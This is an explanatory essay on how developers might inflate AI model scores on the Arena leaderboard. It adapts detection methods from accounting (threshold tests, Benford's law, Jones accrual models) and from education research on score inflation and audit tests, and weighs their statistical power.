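With three variants, a developer that stops at the first success can publish a score just above the rival's on the first attempt, on the second after one failure, or on the third after two. These chances add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4, or 1.75 times the chance for a single variant. The developer publishes a score just below the rival's only if all three fail, and the chance of that is 3 × 1/4, or 0.75 times the chance for a single variant. The ratio of the chance of a score just above to that of one just below is therefore 2.3.

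A developer that publishes the best of 27 variants benefits more from luck than one that stops testing early, but doesn't create a jump in the distribution of scores. A threshold test therefore misses the kind of private testing that Singh and colleagues criticised most.

### On an arena, the threshold moves

No published study appears to have run a threshold test on arena scores, so the calculations here are illustrations. The earnings test uses a fixed threshold, zero profit, but no arena score keeps the same meaning over time. A score of 1,450 might lead the leaderboard one year and rank far down it the next. A developer usually wants to beat a particular rival, so the test should use the new model's score minus the rival's score on the day the new model entered, with a threshold of zero.

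The researcher also has to decide which rival to compare each new model with. Reasonable choices are the current leader, the developer's own previous model, or a competitor the developer names in its announcement, as long as the researcher chooses before looking at the scores. The nearest model in the table would not work, because neighbouring models near the top are only about 3 points apart, so every new model there lands just above one rival and just below another.

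Most new models score below the leader, and very few score far above it, so the distribution slopes down through zero even without manipulation. A simple count would usually show more models just below the leader than just above it, which could hide a real excess of narrow wins.

### How noise blurs the jump

A developer can raise its model's chance of overtaking a rival, but it can't choose the exact score. In McCrary's terms, its control is partial. Even if it could set the model's true strength exactly, random variation in the votes would still move the published score.

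To see how much this matters, suppose the true strengths of new models are spread evenly around the leader's, and every developer whose model would have been up to 5 points weaker than the leader improves it by exactly 5 points. In this extreme case, no model has a true strength in the 5 points below the leader, and twice the usual number are in the 5 points above.

Each model has 3,000 votes, so its published score has a standard error of 6.3 points. Even if the leader's score contains no error, this noise almost completely fills the gap. Of 20 published scores within 5 points of the leader's, about 10.7 would be above it and 9.3 below. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small, a researcher would need about 1,400 models that close to the leader, more than three times the number on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026.

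A sharp jump is possible only if developers make decisions after seeing the score that Arena later publishes. A developer that withholds near misses, or stops testing once a variant is ahead, acts on the measured score, including the part due to luck. Even then, later votes on Arena gradually blur the jump, so a researcher would have to use scores from launch day.

### How many models the test would need

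Very few models enter an arena within a few points of the leader. If one in 20 of the 422 models Raman and colleagues examined had done so, a researcher would have 21 cases.

If 20 models are near the threshold, the distribution has no slope, and nobody has manipulated anything, each model is equally likely to land above or below the threshold. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6, in either direction, is then 11.5%, and for 15 to 5 it is 4.1%. A researcher who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm therefore needs at least 15 of the 20 on one side.

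The test's power depends on how many near misses developers turn into narrow wins. If they turn 40% into wins, for example, the expected split changes from 10 narrow wins and 10 near misses to 14 and 6, which is not statistically significant.

| Near misses turned into narrow wins | Expected split of 20 models | Power with 20 models | Power with 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 to 8 | 13% | 46% |
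| 40% | 14 to 6 | 42% | 98% |
| 60% | 16 to 4 | 80% | Over 99% |
| 80% | 18 to 2 | 99% | Over 99% |

These figures are too optimistic for gaps to the leader, where the distribution slopes. McCrary's method allows for a slope by fitting a line on each side of the cutoff, which makes the estimates much noisier. With his weights, the estimated height at the cutoff has about 4.8 times the variance of an estimate from a plain count over the same range. With ten models on each side, the standard error of θ would be roughly √(4.8 × (1/10 + 1/10)), or 0.98. The distribution would have to be almost seven times as high above the leader as below for the jump to be significant.

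A wider range would include more models, but most of them would have been too far from the leader to overtake it with a small adjustment. Burgstahler and Chuk found the same problem with intervals that were too wide.

### Where a jump might appear

The test would have a better chance where many models face the same fixed cutoff. For example, a company might announce a new version only if it beats the current model by a set margin. If the company kept the scores from all its tests, an auditor could check whether they bunched just above that margin. Outsiders would see only the versions that passed, so every score they saw would be above the cutoff, whether or not anyone had manipulated it.

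Customers could also create a cutoff, for example by considering only models that score at least 1,500. Companies aim for round numbers even when nothing formal depends on them, as the pattern in earnings per share shows. In November 2026 the top 15 models on Arena's text leaderboard scored between 1,493 and 1,527, so several developers may have cared about 1,500. Arena can recalculate every model's score when it changes its method, so a researcher would need to use the scores developers saw at launch.

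A researcher could also collect the launch scores of all released models and note which scores the developers advertised. If the share advertised jumped at the point where a model passes the leader, that would show that developers cared about first place. It wouldn't be evidence of manipulation, because companies naturally advertise good results, but it would identify a threshold worth testing.

A researcher could get a larger sample by combining launches from Arena's text, image, video and web-page rankings, but would need to account for related models from one developer not being independent cases. The researcher could also repeat the test at gaps that nobody has a reason to care about, such as 10 points above the leader. Jumps of a similar size there would suggest a problem with the method, as a jump in secondary trial results would have for Adda and colleagues.

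### Benford's law and invented digits

A different statistical test looks at the digits of the numbers instead of a threshold. In many collections of real figures, low first digits are much more common than high ones. According to Benford's law, the share of numbers that begin with the digit *j* is

log₁₀(1 + 1/j)

This gives 30.1% for 1 and only 4.6% for 9. The law tends to hold for quantities that grow by multiplication, such as money earning compound interest. On a logarithmic scale, the distance from 1 to 2 is much longer than from 9 to 10, so a growing quantity spends more time with a first digit of 1. People who invent figures tend to use the digits too evenly, so investigators have used the law to look for fraud in accounts and economic statistics.

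Benford's law doesn't suit arena scores. Cerqueti and Ventura (2026) point out in *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* that it tends to fail when a dataset is small or its values are confined to a limited range. All of Arena's top 15 text models in November 2026 had scores that began with 14 or 15, so their first digit was always 1. That is far from Benford's distribution, but it isn't evidence for or against manipulation. Multiplying every figure by the same amount, as in a change of currency, doesn't affect Benford's law, but adding a constant does, and LMArena's recipe adds 1,000 points to every score by convention. If it added 2,000 instead, each of those first digits would be 2.

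Cerqueti and Ventura's own test, meant for scores that can take only a limited set of values, applies Benford's percentages to intervals instead of digits. The researcher divides the range on each side of a known cutoff so that the nearest interval contains 30.1% of the observations on that side, the next contains 17.6%, and so on to the ninth, which contains 4.6%. The researcher then keeps only the nearest interval on each side, divides it in the same way, and repeats this as long as the data can still match the percentages closely. If the final intervals above the cutoff have different widths from those below, the distribution is asymmetric, which Cerqueti and Ventura treat as a possible sign of manipulation.

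This requires many observations with many distinct values. By the fourth round, only about 3% of the data is left, which would be 12 of the 427 models on Arena's text leaderboard. Cerqueti and Ventura also require the shares in the nine intervals to differ from Benford's percentages by less than 0.6 percentage points on average. With 20 models on one side of the cutoff, each model is 5% of the total, so even the closest possible split across the intervals differs by 1.2 points on average.

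Even a large arena dataset would probably fail the test without any manipulation, because a distribution can be asymmetric around a cutoff without having a jump there. One of Cerqueti and Ventura's examples uses Islamic parties' margins of victory or defeat in Turkish local elections. Earlier tests had found no jump at zero, but the new method found a clear asymmetry. The parties had lost most of those elections, so more of the margins were below zero. Most new models also score below the leader, so the test could easily give a false sign of manipulation.

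## Unexplained accruals: comparing a score with what fundamentals predict

A company that raises its reported earnings from 8% of its assets to 10% crosses no obvious threshold, so a test for a jump at zero will miss it. Accounting researchers look for this kind of adjustment by predicting part of a company's earnings from its business activity and examining what the prediction doesn't explain. A similar method could compare a model's arena score with the score predicted from its abilities.

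### Earnings that are not yet cash

Accruals are the difference between a company's earnings and the cash its operations bring in. Suppose a company delivers $100,000 of goods in December and the customer pays in January. Ignoring the cost of the goods, the accounts look like this:

| Year | Earnings from the sale | Cash received | Accrual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | $100,000 | 0 | +$100,000 |
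| Payment | 0 | $100,000 | −$100,000 |

This sale is legitimate, and every growing company has many like it. But accruals depend on judgement and timing, so a manager who wants higher earnings can ship goods early or assume that more customers will pay their bills. The textbook chapter *Earnings management* gives the example of Bausch and Lomb, whose contact lens division sold large quantities to distributors in the last two weeks of 1993. Some employees then gave distributors unauthorised rights to return the lenses. The US securities regulator found that the company had overstated its net income for the year by at least $17.6 million, or 11%.

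### Predicting accruals from sales and equipment

Jones (1991), in *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations*, studied 23 US companies that had a reason to look unprofitable. A government commission was investigating whether imports had injured their industries, and a finding of injury could bring them tariffs or quotas. To estimate what each company's accruals would normally have been, Jones used this regression:

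accruals/A = α₁(1/A) + α₂(ΔREV/A) + α₃(PPE/A) + residual

*A* is the company's total assets a year earlier, *ΔREV* is the change in its revenue, and *PPE* is the original cost of its property, plant and equipment. Rising sales usually bring more unpaid customer bills and inventory, which increase accruals. Equipment loses value each year, and this depreciation lowers earnings without using cash. The researcher estimates the three coefficients from the company's earlier years, then applies them to the year under suspicion. The residual for that year is the company's discretionary accruals.

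Suppose a company has assets of $1,000 million, revenue growth of $100 million and equipment that cost $400 million. If α₁ is negligible, α₂ is 0.10 and α₃ is −0.06, its predicted accruals are 1.0% − 2.4%, or −1.4% of assets. If its actual accruals are 1.6% of assets, the difference of 3% of assets, or $30 million, is discretionary.

Jones found that discretionary accruals were unusually low in the years of the investigations, as they would be if managers were trying to lower earnings. The sample was small, but Jones had specified which companies had a motive to manipulate earnings, in which year, and in which direction. A large residual at a randomly chosen company would be much weaker evidence of manipulation.

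When managers book sales early, they raise revenue as well as accruals, so the regression treats some of the manipulation as normal growth. A modified version subtracts the growth in unpaid customer bills from the growth in revenue. If $60 million of the $100 million in new revenue is unpaid, predicted accruals fall to −2.0% of assets, and discretionary accruals rise to 3.6%. The modified version treats all growth in credit sales as suspect, including growth from genuine sales.

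### What happened when researchers added known manipulation

Patricia Dechow, Richard Sloan and Amy Sweeney tested both versions of the Jones model and three simpler models in 1995. They added known amounts of manipulation to the accounts of 1,000 randomly chosen companies and counted how often each model detected it. They simulated delayed expenses, and early sales with and without the matching costs. The modified Jones model did best, but all five models had low power to detect manipulation of a plausible size, between 1% and 5% of assets.

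A replication in *Earnings management* found that tests generally had well under a 50% chance of detecting manipulation below 10% of assets, because the prediction errors were large. The Jones model's median standard error for a single company was about 7% of assets. Bausch and Lomb overstated its profit by only about 0.7% of its assets, a tenth of that standard error.

Testing many companies together helps. Feng, Shan and Taylor (2017), in *How Test Power Impacts Research Relevance*, quote detection rates from a 2005 study that applied the models to groups of 100 companies:

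| Manipulation as a share of assets | Modified Jones model | Model that also compares companies with similar profitability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.2% | 12.8% |
| 2% | 38.0% | 26.8% |
| 4% | 88.4% | 60.0% |

The bottom row is an extreme case, because average net income is itself about 4% of assets.

The last column has lower power because it compares each company with another of similar profitability, which adds the other company's noise. The comparison is meant to reduce false alarms. Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney found that the models flagged too many companies with extreme performance. For example, a company whose sales suddenly boom may legitimately build up inventory and unpaid bills faster than its earlier years would predict. The comparison removes some of these errors, but Collins, Pungaliya and Vijh found in *The effects of firm growth* that models of quarterly accruals still gave too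 many false alarms for fast-growing companies, because accruals don't rise in a straight line with growth. They recommend estimating the relationship separately over different ranges of growth and profitability, which reduced the false alarms without losing power.

Feng and colleagues also tested accrual models on companies that the US regulator had identified as overstating earnings. They chose the cutoff that minimised the weighted total of errors, counting a missed overstatement as 10 to 50 times as bad as a false alarm. The models still missed 84% of the overstatements and wrongly flagged 7% of the other companies. A score that combined accruals with warning signs, such as changes in inventory and in reserves for bad debts, missed about 25% or fewer but raised more false alarms. The researchers could build that score because they had many confirmed cases, whereas Llama 4 Maverick is the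 only confirmed arena case documented this well.

### How Arena adjusts for style

Arena already separates part of a model's score from the rest. The platform introduced its style adjustment in August 2024 in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), partly to explain why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. The method adds terms for style to the Bradley-Terry model:

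log-odds that A beats B = *a* − *b* + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Here *a* and *b* are the models' strengths, each *z* measures how much the two answers differ in one feature, and each γ is the estimated effect of that feature on votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, used four features: length, headings, bold text and lists. For length,

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

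Dividing by the answers' combined length makes a difference of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) matter more when the answers are short. The result is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20.

Suppose γ for length is 0.5, an invented figure. Two models are equally strong, but A's answers have 600 tokens and B's have 400, so *z* is 0.2. A's extra length adds 0.1 to its log-odds, which equals 17 arena points and raises its win rate to 52.5%. The ordinary fit would count those 17 points as part of A's strength, while the adjusted fit attributes them to length and gives both models the same score.

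Li and colleagues found that length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and xAI's Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place and the Llama model reached third. These changes fit users' complaints about the old ranking, but they don't establish that the new one is right.

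The fit estimates the effect of length from repeated battles between the same two models, since the gap in length varies from one battle to the next. If A beats B more often when A's answer is unusually long, the estimate goes up. This is better than comparing long-winded models with terse ones, which may differ in many other ways. But if a model showed a trait to the same degree in every battle, the votes on its battles couldn't separate the trait's effect from the model's strength. The adjustment would have to rely on votes for other models and assume that the trait had the same effect for all of them.

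A model can also win votes with features that the platform doesn't count. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes an extension that also counts emoji and classifies sentiment into five levels, from very negative to very positive. That would cover some of the tuned Maverick's cheerful tone, though not necessarily its compliments. The platform said it would soon add the extension to every category of its leaderboard.

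The length and formatting adjustment now appears to be standard for text models. In August 2025 Arena announced that its search model ranking would default to the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit while it studied how style affected those votes, which implies that other rankings defaulted to adjusted scores. In a later discussion of the platform's public data, the user andreferretti noticed that the style-adjusted text table lacked a Gemini model that the website ranked in its top ten, and Arena staff added it. A rival arena described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) also adjusts for style.

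### Predicting an arena score

The style adjustment doesn't test whether a model's remaining strength is reasonable. A researcher could test this by borrowing Jones's approach and regressing arena scores on separate measures of ability. No published study appears to have done this, so the figures here are invented.

The researcher would give every model the same private tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and so on, then measure the style of its answers to a fixed set of prompts. The outcome should be the score without Arena's style adjustment, because the regression makes its own. Suppose it gives

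score = 1,400 + 4 × ability + 8 × length + 3 × formatting + 2 × emoji + residual

Each predictor is a model's difference from the average model. Ability is in percentage points of correct answers, length in hundreds of words, formatting in headings and lists per answer, and emoji in number per answer.

Model A's accuracy is 8 points above average, and its answers are 50 words longer than average, with one more heading or list and one fewer emoji. Model B's accuracy is only 2 points above average, but its answers are 400 words longer, with four more headings or lists and three more emoji.

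| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Arena score | 1,445 | 1,510 |
| Points above average | 45 | 110 |
| From ability | 32 | 8 |
| From length, formatting and emoji | 5 | 50 |
| Unexplained | 8 | 52 |

Reporting all three parts is important because a developer could hide 32 points gained by padding from a researcher who looked only at the residual. The regression would count those points as explained. Sales recorded early cause the same problem in the original Jones model, because they inflate accruals and also raise the revenue figure used to predict them.

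Whether Model B's 52 unexplained points are unusual depends on how well the regression predicts other models' scores. If the scores have a standard deviation of 50 points and their correlation with the predictions is *r*, the residuals have a standard deviation of

50 × √(1 − r²)

*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) provides the closest evidence on *r*. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues compared how five benchmarks and simulated preferences ranked thousands of open models. Among models with at least 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the plain benchmark average correlated with preference at 0.05 to 0.37. When they gave more weight to the questions that best predicted preference among smaller models, the correlation for models above 70 billion parameters was 0.33 to 0.71. They simulated the preferences with AI models trained to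 imitate people's or GPT-4's choices, so correlations with real arena votes could be higher or lower.

With a correlation of 0.71, the residuals would have a standard deviation of about 35 points. About one untuned model in 15 would then have a residual as large as Model B's. The next table gives the power to detect tuning in a single model, with a 5% chance of a false alarm:

| Correlation between predictions and scores | Gain of 10 points | Gain of 30 points | Gain of 90 points |
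|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 8% | 16% | 62% |
| 0.71 | 9% | 21% | 82% |
| 0.90 | 12% | 39% | 99% |

The test would probably catch tuning on the scale of Maverick's, whose two versions were at least 90 points apart. It would usually miss a gain of 10 points, even though that would move a model near the top up about three places. More votes would hardly help, since random variation in the votes accounts for only about 6 of those 35 points.

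Averaging the residuals of ten models from one developer would raise the power from 21% to 85% against a 30-point gain if the residuals were independent, but they probably wouldn't be. For example, a developer whose models all write good fiction would have a positive average residual if the tests didn't cover fiction.

### When developers also game the predictors

The comparison works only if developers haven't inflated the ability measures too. Suppose a developer trains its model on the kind of questions in the tests, which raises the model's test scores by 5 percentage points without making it more useful. In the invented regression, the model's predicted arena score rises by 20 points, so the developer could add 20 points by tuning for voters and the model would still have no residual.

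Honest developers can also look suspicious. If all the other developers inflated their test results by 5 points, an honest developer's model would appear 5 points less able than it was. Its arena score would be 20 points higher than predicted, even without tuning.

Private questions written after the models' release would prevent most of this, though developers could still train for familiar types of question. Benchmarks weighted by arena votes would be a poor choice. Gutierrez and colleagues found with simulated votes that they predict preference better, but if many models in the data have been tuned for voters, the weights may favour questions those models happen to answer well.

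Tuning can also affect the regression line. Jones could estimate normal accruals from years before the investigations, when the companies had less reason to lower their earnings. Arenas have no obvious period when developers lacked a motive to tune. If every developer gained 30 points by tuning, the regression's constant term would absorb the gain, and the average residual would still be zero. The method can therefore detect unusual amounts of tuning but can't measure how much is normal.

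### Strengths that the tests leave out

The residual will include anything voters reasonably value but the predictors omit, such as unusually good Polish or Japanese, useful questions when a request is unclear, or fewer refusals of harmless requests. Fast-growing companies cause false alarms in accrual models for the same reason.

More predictors would help up to a point. With several hundred models in the regression, the researcher could include tests of languages, creative writing and following instructions. But with only the 40 newest models, 20 predictors would fit much of the random variation, so the residuals would be too small and the predictions for new models would be poor. Predictions may also be wrong for a model much better than any in the regression, because the relationship between test results and votes may change at the top. If nearly all the leading models already answer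 a test correctly, a better model can't score much higher on it, but voters may still notice that it's better.

Comparing residuals by type of prompt would be more informative. A model whose excess comes entirely from Japanese prompts may just be good at Japanese. If the excess is equally large on simple factual questions that nearly every model answers correctly, ability is a less likely explanation, and voters are probably responding to the presentation.

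### When style is useful

The regression also doesn't show whether Model B deserved the 50 points it got from style. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that writes out its steps on a reasoning question, which makes the answer longer but may also make it more likely to be correct. A regression that includes only length and votes will attribute some of the benefit of better reasoning to length. If half of Model B's 32 points for length came from better content, removing all 32 would take away 16 points that the model had earned by being helpful. Arena acknowledges the same difficulty with positive sentiment, which may be more common in good answers.

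Still, voters sometimes reward style that doesn't help them. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and AI models to judge deliberately flawed answers. The judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. So at least some of the reward for length goes to worse answers.

Arena could measure how much presentation affects win rates by having an editor change the length or formatting of a model's answers while keeping the content the same, then showing voters one version or the other at random. Li and colleagues proposed randomised trials of length and formatting in 2024. Such a trial would not show whether voters were right to prefer a longer version, which may have been easier to follow. A researcher could test whether it was by asking voters questions about what they had read.

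### What a large residual justifies

A large residual is a good reason to look more closely at a model. A researcher could check its answers for errors that voters missed, compare the arena version with the public one, or see whether its gain over the previous version also appears on a second test. A low cutoff makes sense at this stage because a false alarm wastes only a few days of work.

The same residual would be poor grounds for a public accusation. Suppose 10 of 100 models had each gained 30 points by tuning, and the correlation between predictions and scores was 0.71. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about two of the tuned models and four or five of the others, so most of the flagged models would not have been tuned. Accrual models have the same problem. If 20 of 1,000 companies had overstated their earnings, accrual models with the error rates that Feng and colleagues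 found would flag about three of the 20 and 69 of the rest. Feng and colleagues also saw almost no sign that decades of such work had substantially affected practice.

A residual also cannot establish intent. A developer may make its model friendlier to climb the leaderboard or because its customers asked for it, and the votes would look the same. Evidence of intent has to come from what the developer wrote, said or did, such as building a special version for the arena and releasing a different one.

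## School gains that a second test did not confirm

A model that scores higher in the arena than a researcher's tests predict may just be good at something those tests left out. Education researchers can check a suspicious gain more directly by looking at a second test of the same subject. Pupils who have learned more mathematics should do better on any reasonable mathematics test. If pupils' scores rise mainly on the test that decides their teachers' bonuses, part of the gain is score inflation, meaning that scores rose more than learning did.

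Researchers call the second test an audit test, and it works best when nobody gains by preparing for it. In the United States they have mostly used the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test taken by a sample of pupils in each state. Pupils and schools don't get their own NAEP results, so teachers have little reason to coach for it. Each pupil also answers only some of the questions, so the full test can cover more of the subject.

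### Kentucky, Texas and Chicago

In the 1990s Kentucky used its state test, KIRIS, to reward and sanction schools, and promised teachers money for better results (Education Week, 1998). Scores rose quickly. *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron, RAND, 1998) examined whether pupils had learned that much more. It is one of several studies that found gains on state tests two to six times as large as those on the national test, NAEP, according to *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016). An earlier review of KIRIS, led by Ronald Hambleton, found that fourth-grade reading scores had risen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, enough to take a typical pupil past 77% of the earlier pupils, with no gain on NAEP.

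Kentucky's educators had doubts too. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reports that they attributed the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

Gains in Texas were so large that people called them the "Texas miracle". Pupils there had to pass the state test to graduate from high school, and the results affected how the state judged teachers and principals. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the state results with NAEP. Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth graders' reading scores rose by 0.31 standard deviations on the state test and 0.13 on NAEP. Black and Hispanic pupils gained up to 0.49 on the state test but about 0.15 on NAEP. The gap between white and minority pupils narrowed quickly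 on the state test but widened slightly on NAEP.

Some of the improvement was real. Fourth graders' NAEP scores in mathematics rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, much faster than in the country as a whole. But their scores on the state test rose even more.

Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the state test. Correlations between tests are normally higher for school averages than for individual pupils, because averaging cancels out much of the luck in each pupil's score. This happened with the researchers' own tests but not when they compared them with the state test:

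| Tests compared | Correlation among pupils | Correlation among schools |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' mathematics and hands-on science | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| State mathematics and state reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| State mathematics and researchers' mathematics | 0.46 | 0.02 |

A school's average on the state mathematics test was therefore almost useless for predicting its average on another mathematics test. With only 20 schools, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5, but even 0.5 would be unusually low. The schools were all in one part of Texas, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to draw conclusions about the rest of the state.

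The economist Brian Jacob studied Chicago, which in 1996 began to hold pupils and schools accountable for test results. In a 2005 paper he reported that scores on the high-stakes test rose sharply, but that younger pupils did no better on a state test with lower stakes. His analysis of individual questions suggested that pupils had gained skills specific to the test and were trying harder. Schools had also shifted effort away from science and social studies, which counted for less.

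### How scores rise faster than learning

Such gains can occur without cheating. Koretz, in Education Week (2008), compared a test to a political poll, which uses a small sample to estimate what a whole population thinks. A test samples a small part of a subject, which works well as long as pupils who know that part tend to know the rest. When the stakes are high, teachers have a reason to concentrate on the part the test samples. If they do, that part no longer represents the subject, even if every question is good.

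Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, describe this with two sets of weights. A topic's test weight is how much the score changes when a pupil gets better at that topic. Its inference weight is how much the topic matters to the conclusion people want to draw, such as how well pupils know mathematics. If the score is a weighted sum, then

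inflation = Σ (test weight − inference weight) × change in performance

where the sum covers every topic, tested or not.

Suppose mathematics consists of ten equally important topics, and the test covers four of them. Teachers move time from the other six to these four. Performance rises by 20 percentage points on the tested topics and falls by 5 on the rest.

| | Inference weight | Test weight | Change in performance |
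|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 4 tested topics | 0.10 | 0.25 | +20 |
| Each of the 6 untested topics | 0.10 | 0 | −5 |

The test score rises by 20 points, but knowledge of mathematics rises by only 5, so 15 points are inflation. An audit test that sampled all ten topics would show the 5-point gain. Koretz and Béguin call this shift of teaching time "reallocation". The pupils really are 20 points better at the tested topics, and the error comes from treating those topics as typical of the whole subject.

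Coaching, by contrast, makes the score misleading even as a measure of the topic tested. Questions about right-angled triangles usually have whole-number answers, so one test-preparation book told pupils to learn the common side ratios, 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A pupil who has memorised them can answer these questions without understanding Pythagoras' theorem. An audit test would need questions on the same theorem with other side ratios to detect this.

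Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, stress that evidence of a test's validity gathered when stakes were low can't justify later using the test for accountability. Likewise, if a study had shown in 2023 that arena votes agreed with expert judgement, it would be weak evidence about arena scores in 2026, when developers have much more to gain from a high rank.

### When two honest tests disagree

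Gains on two tests can also differ because the tests cover different things. Suppose algebra makes up 60% of a state test and 20% of the audit test. If pupils really improve by 10 points in algebra and nowhere else, the state score rises by 6 points and the audit score by 2. The state gain is then three times as large without any coaching, a ratio like those in the audit studies.

For this reason CRESST (2003), a US centre for research on testing, considers a simple comparison of two trends useful only when they differ greatly. It recommends finding out which skills improved and whether people care about those skills. Klein and colleagues thought the difference between the trends in Texas was easily large enough, and asked how different reading and mathematics could be in Texas from the same subjects in the rest of the country.

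Some differences between tests, however, do not excuse a smaller gain on the second one. In the early 2000s a federal panel advised that any growth on NAEP should be enough to confirm growth on a state test, partly because the two tests had different formats. Koretz and Béguin objected that parents and politicians rarely care about a test's format. If pupils can solve a problem only in the format they have practised, the state score overstates what they know.

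The two tests may also cover different pupils. Kentucky's fourth graders made gains in reading on NAEP between 1994 and 1998, but critics pointed to the pupils with disabilities who had not taken it. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a researcher then used the state's test to check NAEP, the audit test. The researcher compared these pupils with similar ones who had taken the state's test and concluded that the gain was as large as originally reported.

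Audit tests are noisy as well. A state's NAEP result typically comes from about 1,750 pupils in each grade and subject, so the standard error of a change between two years is at least 0.034 standard deviations. That was small enough to detect inflation in Texas, where the two tests differed by 0.18 or more over four years, but the differences researchers find now are smaller. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) pooled results from many states from 2009 to 2024, excluding the pandemic years, and estimated that state tests overstate NAEP gains by an average of 0.05 standard deviations every two years. A difference of that size in a single state could easily be chance.

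They also found that a biased test can still be useful. State tests cover nearly every pupil, so their trends are much less noisy than NAEP's. In some cases, correcting the state trend for its usual bias and allowing for noise gave an estimate closer to the true NAEP trend than NAEP's own measurement.

### Audit questions inside the test

Koretz and Béguin proposed putting audit questions into the high-stakes test itself. Some would cover relevant topics that the test usually omits, to detect reallocation. Others would cover familiar topics in an unfamiliar style, to detect coaching. Pupils would answer the audit questions and the predictable ones on the same day and with the same motivation. If they did much better on the predictable questions, or if the difference grew over the years, the scores would probably be inflated.

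Audit questions included from a test's first year give a baseline, but nobody yet knows which patterns teachers will exploit. If the designers wait a few years, they can study past tests and preparation books to write better audit questions, but some inflation will already have happened. They can still compare schools, but total inflation is hard to measure. Designers can also calibrate several sets of audit questions at the start and use a different set each year, so that teachers can't learn what to expect.

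Koretz and Jennings' team tried embedded audit questions in New York, where score inflation was already well known. In the first three years of the state's testing programme, eighth-grade mathematics scores had risen nearly seven times as much as the state's NAEP scores did over four years. The team ran three studies across three grades, using questions it added to field tests and ordinary tests, and questions on standards the state had not tested before.

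In many of the trials, the gap between scores on ordinary and audit questions was larger for pupils who had narrowly missed the "proficient" mark the year before, the group teachers have most reason to coach. Several other trials found no such difference. Pupils answered few audit questions, at most four each in one study, so the method may need many more to be reliable.

### Training a model on arena data

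The nearest equivalent for an arena is an experiment by Singh and colleagues. They gave three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters further training on example answers (fine-tuning). All three copies had the same amount of training, but examples from arena battles made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

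The researchers then tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from arena users. For each prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o compared the copy's answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and picked the better one. The researchers also checked general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The third column below converts the win rates to the arena scale for illustration.

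| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Equivalent lead in arena points | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | −205 | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | −51 | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | −1 | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, from 23.5% to 49.9%, while the MMLU score fell slightly. The standard error of the win-rate difference is only about 3 percentage points, so chance can't explain the increase. Singh and colleagues concluded that the gains were highly specific to arena-style prompts and might be overfitting, where a model learns the peculiarities of a test instead of general skills.

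Arena replied that the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain on the arena, because ArenaHard is a static set of 500 prompts with an AI judge and no human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its ranking of models has a 98.6% correlation with the arena's. But that correlation comes from models that developers had trained in many different ways, and it may not hold for a model trained specifically on arena data, which is the problem Goodhart's law describes. Arena is right that the 204-point difference is not a forecast of an arena score. The experiment still makes it plausible that training on arena data would bring some gain there, since the prompts come from the same users.

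A more basic weakness is that MMLU is a poor audit test for an arena. It mainly measures what a model knows, which a short round of fine-tuning on conversations is unlikely to change much. A model could become far better at following ordinary requests without its MMLU score changing, so the experiment can't establish how much of the gain was inflation. A better check would have had experts judge answers to open-ended requests from people who don't use arenas.

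### Who receives arena prompts, and how often they recur

Developers don't have equal access to the data for this kind of training. A developer that serves its model through its own API sees every prompt the arena sends to the model. Developers whose models run on someone else's servers often have to rely on public data or ask Arena for 20% of the data from their models' battles.

Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all arena data and OpenAI 20.4%. Another 29.7% went to 83 open-weight models and 8.9% to 41 fully open-source ones. Arena objected that a figure of 8.8% for open models left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma, and put the correct share at 40.9%. The study's open-weight and open-source shares add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure. Arena also said that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better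 experience.

Private testing also gives developers data. When Cohere tested three variants instead of one, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. A developer that tests dozens of variants can therefore benefit both from choosing the best variant and from collecting prompts to train the next one.

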